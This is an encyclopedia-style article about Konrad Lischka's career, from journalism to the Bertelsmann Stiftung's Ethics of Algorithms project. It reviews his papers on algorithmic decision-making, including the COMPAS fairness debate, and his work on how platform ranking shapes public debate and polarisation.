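# Konrad Lischka: from digital journalism to the ethics of algorithms

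## Career, employers and collaborators

Konrad Lischka is a German journalist who became a policy analyst. By his own account, he has written about digital society since 1999, in books, essays and blogs. He was deputy head of Netzwelt, the technology desk of the news site Spiegel Online, then worked for the government of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. In 2016 he joined the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large private foundation, where he led the project "Ethik der Algorithmen" (Ethics of Algorithms). The project dealt with software that helps decide, for example, who gets a loan or a job interview, and Lischka co-wrote three of its papers in 2017 and 2018. He is not Burkhard Lischka, a Social Democrat who sat in the German parliament in the same years.

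### Journalism and books

Lischka took a degree in journalism and trained at the Deutsche Journalistenschule in Munich. Computer games were one of his early subjects. His book *Spielplatz Computer* ("Playground Computer", 2002), which the Hanover publisher Heise issued in its Telepolis series, covers their culture, history and aesthetics. In *Germans at Play*, a review for the journal *Game Studies*, Anja Rau (2004) described him as a popular face among the journalists who took games seriously. He wrote articles and book chapters on games and appeared in television documentaries, including a four-part series that the public broadcaster ZDF aired in 2003.

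Rau counted the book among the first comprehensive German introductions to the computer game as a cultural artefact. She thought its easy mix of journalism and theory brought the subject to readers outside a handful of media studies departments who did not necessarily know English. But she found it lacking in depth, because Lischka covered economics, politics, violence, gender, storytelling and the archiving of old software in some 130 pages of running text. As one example, she pointed to his quotation from the Nintendo designer Shigeru Miyamoto, who said that his team makes the rules first, then the characters, and comes up with a story last. Rau objected that Lischka, who described games in the terms of literary theory, had overlooked how small a part this way of working leaves to the story. She thought the book summarised the debate without advancing it, though it was thoroughly researched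 and had an 18-page bibliography sorted by topic.

Lischka's three later policy papers also gather and organize other people's findings for a wider public, so their worth depends on how well he and his co-authors chose and weighed their material.

After his training, Lischka was editor-in-chief of *bücher*, a magazine about books, and then deputy head of Netzwelt. He was already writing about regulation in an article dated 18 January 2013, written with Christian Stöcker for Spiegel Online International, the site's English edition. According to the summary in European Sources Online's *Data Protection* (2013), the article gave an overview of the debate in Brussels over the European Union's plans to strengthen data protection on the web, and large internet firms and lobbyists were fighting those plans. The plans became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May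 2018.

The article reported a dispute over how to define private data. Companies wanted flexibility and few strict rules. La Quadrature du Net's *The European Union Closes in on Data Privacy Legislation* reproduces the passage in which they argued that too much regulation would work like a corset and strangle innovation and growth. Civil rights activists opposed them. Lischka and Stöcker did not pretend to be neutral. Their opening sentence speaks of "hysteria" over the coming rules and attributes the most extreme of the lobbyists' warnings to a law firm, Field Fisher Waterhouse. They also warned that corporations might choose the country of their European headquarters according to the strength of its data protection. This concern remained relevant after the draft stage, since several of the largest American platforms have their European headquarters in Dublin, and under the finished regulation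 the Irish authority takes the lead in supervising them.

Stöcker was the senior of the two at Netzwelt. According to the Drucker Forum's *Speakers Bios & Abstracts*, he had worked at Spiegel Online since 2005 and had headed the desk since 2011. He also had a doctorate in cognitive psychology, which was useful background for the paper on the digital public that he and Lischka wrote four years later.

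### The state chancellery

Between his work in journalism and at the foundation, Lischka worked on media and internet policy as *Referent* for digital society in the state chancellery of North Rhine-Westphalia, the office that serves the state's premier. A *Referent* is a desk officer who prepares policy for others to decide. Lischka's biography places the post after Spiegel Online and before 2016 but gives no exact dates, and it lists no laws or programmes that he worked on.

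The order of the three careers has some bearing on the papers. Lischka had worked as a journalist and then inside a state government before he recommended new duties for ministries and regulators in 2018.

### The foundation and its project

Reinhard Mohn, who built the Bertelsmann publishing house into an international media group, founded the Bertelsmann Stiftung in 1977. The foundation is based in Gütersloh, North Rhine-Westphalia, and together with related foundations it owns most of the group's capital. It designs its own projects, hires staff or commissions experts to carry them out, and publishes the results in the hope of influencing public policy. It does not make grants to outside applicants. The group's businesses include the broadcaster RTL, which competes with Google and Facebook for advertising. This commercial interest is relevant to the foundation's papers on search engines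 and social networks, though it does not by itself count against their arguments.

According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's project page, *Ethics of Algorithms* examines how algorithmic decision-making affects society and promotes systems that create "more participation for all" in social life. The foundation holds that what is socially meaningful should guide their design, rather than what is technically possible. Three terms from this description recur throughout Lischka's papers.

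*Algorithmic decision-making* (ADM) is the use of software to score, sort or predict in order to make or shape decisions about people. Suppose a customer orders a washing machine online and wants to pay after delivery. The shop sends her name and address to a credit agency, whose software returns a score. If the score is high enough, the shop offers payment by invoice; otherwise it asks for the money in advance, and in either case nobody at the shop assesses the customer.

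The *ADM process* is the software together with its setting: who sets its goal, who acts on its output, who checks it and how people can object. In the example, this includes the manager who chose the cut-off, the clerk who may or may not overrule the score, and the agency's procedure for correcting a wrong entry. If the agency has mixed up the customer's file with that of a debtor of the same name, two shops with identical software will treat her differently when only one has a working complaints desk, and inspecting the code alone would not reveal that difference.

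*Participation* (in German *Teilhabe*) means people's fair access to social goods such as education, work, credit and public debate. The project judged ADM by this standard, which is broader than a ban on discrimination. A credit score could treat men and women alike and still shut out everyone who has recently moved to the country and has no payment history there. The standard is also less exact than a legal test, because it does not specify how much access is enough, or how to weigh the customer whom the shop turns away against the others, who pay higher prices when buyers default.

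### Co-authors and the paper series

The project published its work mainly as a numbered series of discussion papers, *Impuls Algorithmenethik*. By May 2018 five had appeared.

| No. | Authors | Title | Year | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Konrad Lischka, Anita Klingel | *Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten* (When Machines Judge People) | 2017 | Case studies of ADM |
| 2 | Kilian Vieth, Ben Wagner | *Teilhabe, ausgerechnet* (Calculating Participation) | 2017 | How ADM affects participation |
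| 3 | Konrad Lischka, Christian Stöcker | *Digitale Öffentlichkeit* (The Digital Public) | 2017 | Algorithms and public debate |
| 4 | Katharina Zweig | *Wo Maschinen irren können* (Where Machines Can Err) | 2018 | Sources of error, and who is responsible for them |
| 5 | Stephan Dreyer, Wolfgang Schulz | *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?* (What does the GDPR do for automated decision systems?) | 2018 | Data protection law |

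Lischka's third paper, on proposed remedies, followed the same month. He wrote it with Julia Krüger, a freelance social scientist in Berlin who compares internet policy across countries and is particularly interested in content regulation, data and consumer protection, and machine learning. Philipp Otto, of the Berlin think tank iRights.Lab, reviewed it. The Bertelsmann Stiftung lists all three of Lischka's papers as working papers in *Project News*, its English publication list. Two of them appeared late in English. European Sources Online dates *When Machines Judge People* to May 2017, but *The Digital Public* to January 2018 and *Machines in the Service of Humankind?*, the paper with Krüger, to November 2018.

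The outside authors brought specialist knowledge that the in-house team lacked. Zweig, a computer scientist, follows an ADM process from design to use in her paper and asks where errors enter and who answers for them. Dreyer and Schulz, media lawyers from Hamburg, examined the GDPR, which Lischka and Stöcker had covered as a draft in 2013. The foundation's English headline for a study on the same question was that monitoring algorithmic systems "will need more than the EU's GDPR". Vieth and Wagner wrote about the standard for judging ADM. Their German title puns on *ausgerechnet*, which means both "calculated" and "of all things". The website of the project's successor, reframe[Tech], dates their paper to 2 June 2017 and a companion piece on determining an ADM system's potential impact to 30 June. It presents both as initial suggestions, so in mid-2017 the project had a standard for judging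 ADM but only the beginnings of a method for applying it.

At the foundation, Lischka belonged to a digitalisation task force headed by Ralph Müller-Eiselt. Müller-Eiselt later directed the programme "Digitalisierung und Gemeinwohl" (Digitalization and the Common Good), which came to include the project. Another colleague, Sarah Fischer, had written a doctoral thesis on trust in health websites. She and Thomas Petersen of the Allensbach institute, a polling organisation, produced *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt* (What Germany Knows and Thinks about Algorithms), a survey of the German public. The survey collected new data, which Lischka did not set out to do in any of his own papers.

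Lischka also spoke for the project in public, often with his old colleague. In May 2017 he and Stöcker gave a talk at the Berlin internet conference re:publica on filter bubbles, the idea that personalised feeds show people only what they already believe. The video is on reframe[Tech] under the title "What we really know about filter bubbles". A year later they returned with a panel on the digital public. DemoRESILdigital's *Discussion at the re:publica 18*, a notice from a research group at the University of Münster, lists Lischka as head of the project and Stöcker, by then at HAW Hamburg, a university of applied sciences, as moderator. Lischka sat on the panel with the Münster researcher Lena Frischlich; Judith Simon, a professor of ethics in information technology; and Linus Neumann, a hacker and spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club.

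The project's blog, algorithmenethik.de, covered current cases for general readers. In October 2017, Noëlle Rohde wrote there about Australian software that checked welfare payments and generated false debts for 20,000 people. Several of the project's pages use Lischka's photographs of circuit boards.

### After 2018

The last dated sources found that show Lischka as head of the project are the panel of 3 to 5 May 2018 and his paper with Krüger, which reframe[Tech] introduced in a blog post on 14 May. His last publication found for the foundation is the English edition of that paper, from November 2018. The record contains no departure date, later employer or direct successor.

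A later website under the name Konrad Lischka may or may not be his. It offers analysis, research, consulting and management in the non-profit sector, and the publishing platform Ghost lists it in its directory. Its posts run from December 2024 to June 2025, and one compares the density of industrial robots in China, Germany and the United States. The listing names no employer and does not identify the site's author as the former project head.

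The project continued and widened its scope. Its later English publications include a comparison of how well EU countries had prepared for automated decisions, a submission to an EU consultation and the *Automating Society Report*, which found a vast increase in algorithmic systems in Europe while transparency, oversight and competence were still lacking. In 2021 Fischer and the communication researcher Cornelius Puschmann examined how German media write about algorithms and AI. In its press release, *Medialer Diskurs ueber Algorithmen mit blinden Flecken beim Gemeinwohl* (2021), the Bertelsmann Stiftung called their study the first systematic analysis of the subject. Fischer and Puschmann found that technical and economic themes dominated the coverage, while the common good and the views of politicians and civil society came up too seldom. In the study itself, the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2021)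 wrote that the project aimed to make the debate more factual, much as Lischka and Stöcker had tried to do with their talk on filter bubbles.

The first later leader named in the documents is Julia Gundlach, who signed the foreword to a further Allensbach survey as co-leader of "Ethik der Algorithmen", alongside Müller-Eiselt as programme director. On 6 September 2022, she and Lajla Fetic announced that the project had become "reframe[Tech] – Algorithms for the Common Good". They described its tasks as developing solutions that reduce the risks of algorithms and encouraging their use in the public interest. The new project also looked for ways to make the use of algorithms in public administration visible, and project manager Vanessa Weeke helped to test these methods.

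## Nine case studies of software that judges people

*When Machines Judge People* (Lischka and Klingel, 2017), the earliest of Lischka's three policy papers, describes nine cases of algorithmic decision-making, most of them from the United States. Each case study covers, in the same order, what the software produces, which data and logic it uses, what consequences follow, how well others have evaluated it, and what remains open for discussion. Where Germany had something comparable, the paper also describes the situation there. Each case illustrates one typical fault, although Lischka and Klingel point out that the faults often occur together in practice.

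| Case | Lesson |
|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending in US courts | Make sure that wrong predictions can come to light |
| Chicago's police list of people at risk of violence | Keep to the purpose that the developers had in mind |
| Predicting lead poisoning in Chicago | Ask whether the remedy suits the problem before making it more efficient |
| Mapping poverty from satellite images | Agree in public on how to measure a social problem |
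| Face recognition at the FBI | Evaluate the whole system, including its indirect effects |
| Online personality tests for job applicants | Keep a variety of systems, so that one test cannot bar a person everywhere |
| University admissions in France | Let independent outsiders check the system |
| Burglary forecasts for small areas | Study how the system and its surroundings affect each other |
| Credit scoring in the US | Do not use a score to answer unrelated questions |

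Cases like these can show that a fault occurs and how it arises. The FBI tested whether its software included the wanted person in a list of 50 possible matches, and found that it did 86 percent of the time. It never tested how often the software proposed an innocent person, or how well it did with shorter lists, although the default length was 20. This case shows that an agency can use a system widely without measuring its errors, but the nine cases can't show how many agencies do this, because they were picked for their faults. The foundation came closer to a count in January 2019, when it published an inventory of automated decision-making in the EU with the research group AlgorithmWatch, which Bertelsmann Stiftung's *When Machines Decide* (2019) announced.

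Lischka and Klingel also relied on other people's evaluations. For the FBI case they used the work of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, and for Chicago that of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. For job tests they had little more than press reports, companies' own statements and the writings of Cathy O'Neil, a critic of such software. This reliance also affects the selection of cases, since a secret system that nobody has investigated is unlikely to become a case study. They acknowledged that their analysis depended on outside investigators, and wrote that public debate should not have to depend on them.

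### COMPAS and the ProPublica analysis

The paper's first case is COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. The assessment takes an hour and requires an interview, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance fact sheet *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*. The answers to its 137 questions come from police files and from the person being assessed. The questions include whether a parent has ever been arrested, how many friends take drugs, and whether a hungry person has the right to steal. Northpointe has not published the weight of each answer.

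The result is a score from 1 to 10, which the manual labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). The score ranks a person against a norm group of 7,381 offenders whom various agencies assessed in 2004 and 2005. A score of 8 places a person between the 70th and 80th percentiles of that group and does not mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending.

The same answers could therefore produce a different score if the norm group changed. Lischka and Klingel wrote that its members had been assessed in prisons, but *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report from Wisconsin, lists 52.6 percent from probation agencies, 33.8 percent from state prisons and parole agencies, and 13.6 percent from jails. Compared with this group, Wisconsin's prisoners scored higher and its offenders in the community scored lower. The draft recommended comparing them with earlier Wisconsin offenders instead.

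Judges have cited COMPAS when sentencing defendants. Wisconsin police arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 for driving a car that had been used in a shooting, and the judge who sentenced him said COMPAS had identified him as a major risk to the community. Yet a court opinion in the case, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Fairness*, describes the tool as an aid to corrections officials in placing offenders, managing them and planning their treatment.

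In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica made COMPAS widely known with *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which called the software biased against black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records by name and date of birth. For 7,214 people they could check whether a new charge followed within two years. They counted every medium or high score as a warning.

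| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders who had received a warning | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders whom the tool had rated low | 28% | 48% |
| Share of warnings that proved right | 63% | 59% |

Overall, 61 percent of the warnings proved right, but only 20 percent of those about violent crime.

The top row is easy to misread. It shows that 45 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend had received a warning, not that 45 percent of those with a warning did not reoffend. Among defendants with a warning, 37 percent of the black and 41 percent of the white defendants did not reoffend, a small difference in the opposite direction. Lischka and Klingel reported that the proportion was twice as high for black people but did not make clear what it was a proportion of. Kolleck and Orwat (2020) confused the two measures in *Mögliche Diskriminierung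 durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen*, a background paper from the German parliament's technology assessment office. They wrote that 45 percent of black offenders in the high-risk group had remained law-abiding, against 24 percent of white ones.

The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed the data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and rejected the charge of bias. They found that a given score meant roughly the same for black and white defendants. Police rearrested 35 percent of the black and 29 percent of the white defendants with low scores, 56 and 53 percent of those with medium scores, and 75 and 73 percent of those with high scores. Overall, they rearrested 52 percent of the black and 39 percent of the white defendants. Northpointe also objected, in a reply summarised in Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, that the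 reporters had ignored this overall difference. ProPublica stood by its findings.

Flores and colleagues also objected to how the reporters had tested the scales. The reporters had used data on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed these scales for people already under supervision after a conviction. They had also merged medium with high scores. When the critics counted only high scores as warnings, false alarms fell to 14 percent of black and 5 percent of white non-reoffenders, but the gap between the groups became larger in proportion, which weakens this last objection as a defence of the software.

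Lischka and Klingel cited the three as defending the results as fair, which overstates their position. The three found no bias in the predictions but expressly did not endorse using such tools at sentencing.

### Why two ideas of fairness clash

Both sides calculated correctly, but they were testing different ideas of fairness. The article's critics wanted a warning to be equally reliable for both groups. The reporters wanted people who would not reoffend to face the same risk of a false alarm in both groups. An invented example shows why a tool can rarely satisfy both.

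Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 60 people in A and 30 in B will reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 80 percent of the future reoffenders, and 75 percent of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 60 | 30 |
| People who will not | 40 | 70 |
| Reoffenders the tool catches | 48 | 24 |
| All warnings | 64 | 32 |
| False alarms | 16 | 8 |
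| False alarms as a share of non-reoffenders | 16 of 40 = 40% | 8 of 70 = about 11% |

A warning means the same in both groups, yet a harmless member of A is three and a half times as likely to receive one. The general relation is

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s,

where p is the share of the group that reoffends, v the share of warnings that are right, and s the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches. If v and s are the same for both groups, the false-alarm rates must differ whenever p does.

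Adjusting the tool to equalize the false-alarm rates creates another problem. Lowering A's rate to B's while keeping its warnings 75 percent reliable would let the tool identify only about 14 of A's 60 reoffenders. Raising B's rate to 40 percent would produce 28 false alarms and 24 correct warnings, so less than half of the warnings in B would be right. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool raises no false alarms.

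Lischka and Klingel concluded that society should debate which idea of fairness to adopt before a court uses such a tool. The debate about COMPAS began only after years of use, and until then the designers' choice stood. In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long argued against using one of the two measures, equal false-alarm rates, to judge fairness. If he is right, the arithmetic still holds, but there is no dilemma because a tool can give up equal false-alarm rates without becoming less fair.

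Both measures are also limited by the data, which record arrests and charges rather than offences. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for everyone and still reflect biased policing. Flores and colleagues acknowledged this possibility when they wrote that the differing rates describe the justice system as well as the defendants.

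### Asymmetric learning

The paper's lesson from COMPAS is about whether a system's mistakes can be discovered. Lischka and Klingel called learning asymmetric when the design of the process reveals only certain kinds of error, as in a court that releases people with low scores and jails people with high ones.

1. The tool gives a defendant a low score and the judge releases him. If he commits another crime, the police record it, and the error is visible.
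2. The tool gives another defendant a high score and the judge jails him. Suppose that he would not have reoffended. He has no chance to prove it, and no record of the error exists.
3. The developers later check the tool against the records. They find the reoffenders it missed but not the people it wrongly flagged, so they have reason to make it stricter and none to make it more lenient.
4. Prison may meanwhile have brought the second man into contact with other criminals. If he offends after his release, the high score appears to have been right.

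The paper suggested releasing people with high scores under close supervision instead of imprisoning them, because a prediction would then have more chance of being proved wrong.

The asymmetry was not complete in Broward County. ProPublica counted 1,282 people who had received a warning and had no new charge within two years, which was possible only because many people with warnings were free for much of that time. The argument is stronger where a high score nearly always leads to prison. The paper presents retraining COMPAS on such one-sided records as a danger but does not show that Northpointe did so.

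Job tests fit the argument better. Kyle Behm, an engineering student who had been successfully treated for bipolar disorder, applied for minimum-wage jobs and was rejected by seven employers that used similar online personality tests. If he had then become a manager at an eighth company, none of the seven would have learned that its test had misjudged him. Employers also lose little when they wrongly reject an applicant for these jobs, so they have hardly any reason to look for such errors.

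### Later checks and present use of COMPAS

Later work has cast doubt on the data and the scores. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the files on reoffending within two years, which many other researchers had used. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, reports an attempt to infer parts of the secret formula from public records. The results contradict some of ProPublica's claims about the formula and suggest that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed, which can harm defendants whichever idea of fairness a court adopts.

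COMPAS remains in use. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections says in its reentry report for fiscal year 2025 that it assesses people with the tool from intake onwards, and that the results influence which programmes they enter and how it supervises them.

Michigan planned to start testing a different system in selected men's prisons on December 1, 2026. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30 percent more accurately, but *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) notes that their announcement does not explain how they arrived at the figure. The maker, the nonprofit Recidiviz, denies that the system uses AI to classify prisoners, and *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* (Knutsson, 2026) describes it as a rules-based algorithm. It still fits within the scope of Lischka's project, since the French admissions software also followed fixed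 rules.

### Chicago's list and French admissions

From 2013 the Chicago police kept a Strategic Subject List of people with criminal records. Lischka and Klingel put the number on it at about 1,400. Software gave each person a score of up to 500 for the risk of being involved in a shooting or murder, as victim or perpetrator. The list was meant for prevention, and officers, often with social workers, visited some 1,300 people to offer help. RAND's evaluators found that officers had received no practical direction about what to do with the people on the list. In the first year it had no perceptible effect on gun violence, but being on it raised a person's chance of arrest for a shooting, possibly because detectives used it to find suspects. Only three of the 405 people murdered between March 2013 and March 2014 had been on the list.

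The police answered in 2016 that more than 80 percent of the people arrested over shootings that year were on the list. This is weak evidence for the predictions, because detectives who use the list to decide where to look will be more likely to arrest people on it.

The French case mainly concerns the secrecy of Admission Post-Bac, the education ministry's system for assigning school leavers to courses. In 2015 it assigned about 740,000 of them to more than 11,000 courses, and 60 percent got their first choice. Applicants could rank up to 24 courses. If a course had too many applicants, the software gave priority to those from the local school district, then considered how high they had ranked the course, and finally drew lots. The sociologist Leila Frouillou found that pupils from the districts of Créteil and Versailles, near Paris, had a much better chance of entering the capital's elite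 universities than pupils from Marseille or Lyon, whatever their qualifications. Because housing near Paris is expensive, the priority for local applicants also favoured wealthier pupils.

The pupils' organisation Droits des lycéens asked for the code in January 2016. The ministry sent it in October, after that year's deadlines, on paper and with no explanation of the variables. Lischka and Klingel could not tell whether the ministry had overlooked the social effect or accepted it to achieve another aim, but argued that it should have allowed outside scrutiny in either case. They also thought independent review without publication of every detail might sometimes be better than full disclosure, because some families who knew the rules had moved to a favoured district shortly before the final exams.

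### Lead poisoning and poverty maps

One of the two mainly hopeful cases comes from Chicago, where most homes date from before the 1978 ban on lead paint. The city could order renovation only after a doctor had diagnosed a child with lead poisoning. Researchers at the University of Chicago used 2.5 million blood tests and 120,000 home inspections to rank buildings and children by risk, so that inspectors could visit before a child was poisoned. The health department was still validating the model in 2016. In 2015 it had only eleven inspectors and three nurses for this work, a quarter of its 2010 staff. Lischka and Klingel warned that a better ranking might merely make up for such cuts and distract from whether the city should spend more on prevention.

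The evidence for the poverty maps was stronger. A Stanford team trained a neural network to find features in daytime satellite images, such as roads and farmland, that are associated with bright or dark areas at night. The team then used household surveys to learn which of these features indicate poverty. For villages in Rwanda, the estimates of household wealth had a correlation of 0.75 with the survey results, compared with 0.62 for a method based on mobile phone data. The Stanford method also worked fairly well in countries whose surveys it had not used. The authors thought it helped that development agencies had long agreed on how to measure poverty, so only the prediction method was new. No aid organisation was using the maps yet, so their benefit to poor villages was still a conjecture.

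### Germany in 2017

Germany was well behind the United States in most of these uses. Its courts did not use risk predictions, and its border control used face recognition at only seven airports. Its universities set their own admission criteria, so one central formula had less influence than in France. Burglary forecasting was further along, with 14 pilot projects and tests. One program, Precobs, predicted further break-ins within squares of 250 by 250 metres and used no personal data. The railway company Deutsche Bahn had announced a trial of face recognition cameras at Berlin's Südkreuz station.

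In a 2016 survey, 6 percent of the 1,000 largest companies said they selected job applicants by computer, but four in ten job seekers in the same study had encountered automated selection at least once. Both figures can be true because a person may apply to many employers, including smaller ones.

Lischka and Klingel saw Germany's late start as a chance to learn from mistakes abroad. In the preface, Lischka and Müller-Eiselt wrote that Germans should discuss whether to use such systems, as well as how. They argued that when a society has chosen to share a risk among all its members, software must not shift that risk back to individuals.

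## A review of research on how ranking shapes public debate

Lischka's second policy paper, *Digitale Öffentlichkeit* (Lischka and Stöcker 2017), examines how search engines and social networks affect public debate by selecting what people see. Far more people use these services than encounter court software or job tests. Lischka and Stöcker reviewed studies from psychology, computer science and communication research, along with usage surveys and the companies' descriptions of their rankings. They called the result a first, tentative contribution. The English edition, *The Digital Public*, makes the same argument.

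Lischka and Stöcker began with a mistake at Facebook, which used to take a click on "hide" as a sign that a user disliked a post. In 2015 the company discovered that 5 percent of users did 85 percent of the hiding, and that they hid even posts they had just commented on. A survey showed that these users were quite satisfied. They were tidying their feeds, as other people delete old e-mail. Facebook had counted the clicks correctly but misinterpreted them, and Lischka and Stöcker argued that much of what such companies measure can be misread in a similar way.

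### How much influence the services have

The paper calls these services intermediaries because they select and rank content made by others. It leaves out WhatsApp because the app showed messages without ranking them, although almost three quarters of German internet users opened it every day.

The main usage figures come from German surveys of 2016. More than 57 percent of internet users followed current events through intermediaries, including 37.9 percent through Google, 24.1 percent through Facebook and 2.1 percent through Twitter. Only 6 percent called social networks their most important source of news, though the share was much higher among young people. Lischka and Stöcker concluded that intermediaries have "a large but not defining influence" on public opinion, compared with edited media such as television. An English summary on the reframe[Tech] website has "neither a large nor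 defining influence", which contradicts the full text.

These surveys show where people find news but not whether it changes their minds. The two kinds of media also overlap, because more than half of those who got news online had used a search engine or social network to reach the sites of newspapers, magazines and broadcasters. The figures are also old. In the United States, a quarter of adults now name social media as their main source of news, according to a survey cited in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues.

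### From a post to its reach

Suppose a local newspaper posts two articles on Facebook, one about the town's budget and one about a fight at the swimming pool. Facebook's software records how many people click on, like, comment on or share each article, how long the post stays on their screens, and how soon they come back after following the link. It uses these signals to estimate who else is likely to react, and puts the article about the fight near the top of those people's feeds. More people then see it and react, which moves it higher still. The budget article stays online, but hardly anyone sees it.

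Lischka and Stöcker described this as a separation of publication from reach. Anyone can publish, but attention depends on reactions and on the software that interprets them. People can react only to what the software has already shown them, so their reactions are not an independent vote. The companies also keep changing how their platforms work. When Facebook began to suggest "People You May Know" in 2008, the number of new links between users nearly doubled, and such links help determine what each user sees. Lischka and Stöcker therefore doubted that anyone could put reactions and ranking in a simple order of cause and effect.

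An editor might put the budget on the front page because it affects every resident, even if few people want to read about it. German journalists also have a press code that requires them to respect the truth. Facebook's published principles did not mention truth. The company wrote that its business was matching people with the stories they found most meaningful, not picking issues for the world to read about. Under such a rule, a false story that provokes strong reactions can reach more people than a correct one.

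The difference is one of degree. Editors have always considered what interests their readers, and they now watch social networks to find out. Google considered the words on a page and the links to it as well as users' behaviour, and paid people to rate its results using a 160-page handbook. But users easily mistake a high rank for a sign of quality. In 2017 the actor William Shatner sent his 2.5 million Twitter followers an article from a conspiracy website that smeared the cancer doctor David Gorski. When asked why he had not used Gorski's accurate Wikipedia entry, he said that the other page ranked higher in Google's results.

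### Why quick reactions are a poor measure

The psychological part of the argument relies on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast, automatic and prone to error, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and takes effort. Platforms make clicking and liking as easy as possible, so they mostly collect System 1 reactions. If the software then treats these reactions as judgements of relevance, it spreads the errors of hasty thinking to a large audience and makes them look objective.

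Lischka and Stöcker supported this with studies of individual steps in the process. The web analytics company Chartbeat found in 2013 that the number of tweets about an article had little to do with how much of it people read. Stieglitz and Dang-Xuan analysed 5,636 posts on the Facebook pages of German parties and found that more negative posts received more comments, but found no such effect for positive posts. In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative ones, and those who saw fewer emotional posts of either kind wrote less. A company that wants its users to be active therefore has a reason to show them emotional posts.

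None of these studies tracks both the reactions a post gets and how many people the platform then shows it to. Stieglitz and Dang-Xuan showed that negative posts drew comments, but not that Facebook then showed those posts to more people. Lischka and Stöcker admitted that they could not separate the effect of the ranking from that of human behaviour.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) later formalized the argument. In its model, a user without a System 1 stays only as long as the content is worthwhile, so a longer visit generally means a happier user. Whenever an item appeals to System 1, a user with both systems moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave, and so may stay for a long time even if the content isn't worthwhile.

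Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) provided better evidence in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter conducted in February 2023. They collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then judged each tweet without knowing where Twitter would have ranked it. The ranked tweets were more emotional and more hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected. This supports Lischka and Stöcker, because the comparison accounts for whom people had chosen to follow. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but may have shown them more tweets that agreed with their views.

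*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) professed with those expressed in posts. Posts from accounts they followed matched their values moderately well (a correlation of 0.30), but posts that the ranking promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). Likes and reposts, the effortless reactions that worried Lischka and Stöcker, fitted people's values fairly well. Replies did not, although they take more effort than likes, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The urge to contradict may therefore be a bigger problem than haste. The evidence for this is thin, since only 6.8 percent of the recorded reactions were replies and the study did not test cause and effect.

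### Filter bubbles and polarisation

The American author Eli Pariser, who coined the term "filter bubble" in 2011, feared that personalisation would fragment society. Lischka and Stöcker, who were more cautious than Pariser, discussed filter bubbles in their re:publica talk shortly before their paper came out, and returned to the wider subject in a February 2018 article on the reframe[Tech] website.

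Researchers at Facebook reported in 2015 that its ranking made conservatives about 5 percent and liberals about 8 percent less likely to see opposing content than content that suited them, and that users' own choices mattered more. Critics objected that the researchers worked for the company and that comparing the two effects played down the effect of ranking. A study of 50,000 Americans found that people who reached articles through social networks and search engines read more one-sided news but also saw more opposing views, though both effects were modest. Boxell and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2012 polarisation grew most among Americans over 75, who used the internet least.

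Lischka and Stöcker thought worries about filter bubbles were only partly justified. They still believed that ranking, human psychology and users' choices together increased polarisation among some people, especially those who already held extreme views. This claim was stronger than their evidence supported. Studies of conspiracy theorists on Facebook had shown that like-minded people gather and ignore contrary facts, but such people might do so under any ranking.

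If heavy users of a ranked feed hold more extreme views, the feed may have changed their views, people with extreme views may use it more, or their country's politics may explain both. Adding more studies of this correlation to a review cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers have to change the ranking for randomly chosen people and compare them with others. None of the studies on polarisation that the paper cited had done so.

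The first large experiments were published in 2023. Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had altered users' feeds around the 2020 American election. They replaced the ranking with chronological order, removed reshared posts, or showed less content from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, and for a time this looked like strong evidence that ranking mattered little to political attitudes.

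Gauthier and colleagues found a possible flaw in that conclusion. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of views about policy and current events. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change users' views. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching the ranking off. Meta's users had also used a ranked feed before the academics removed it, so its effects may have persisted in the same way. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because only 1,206 participants in the X study had started with the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves.

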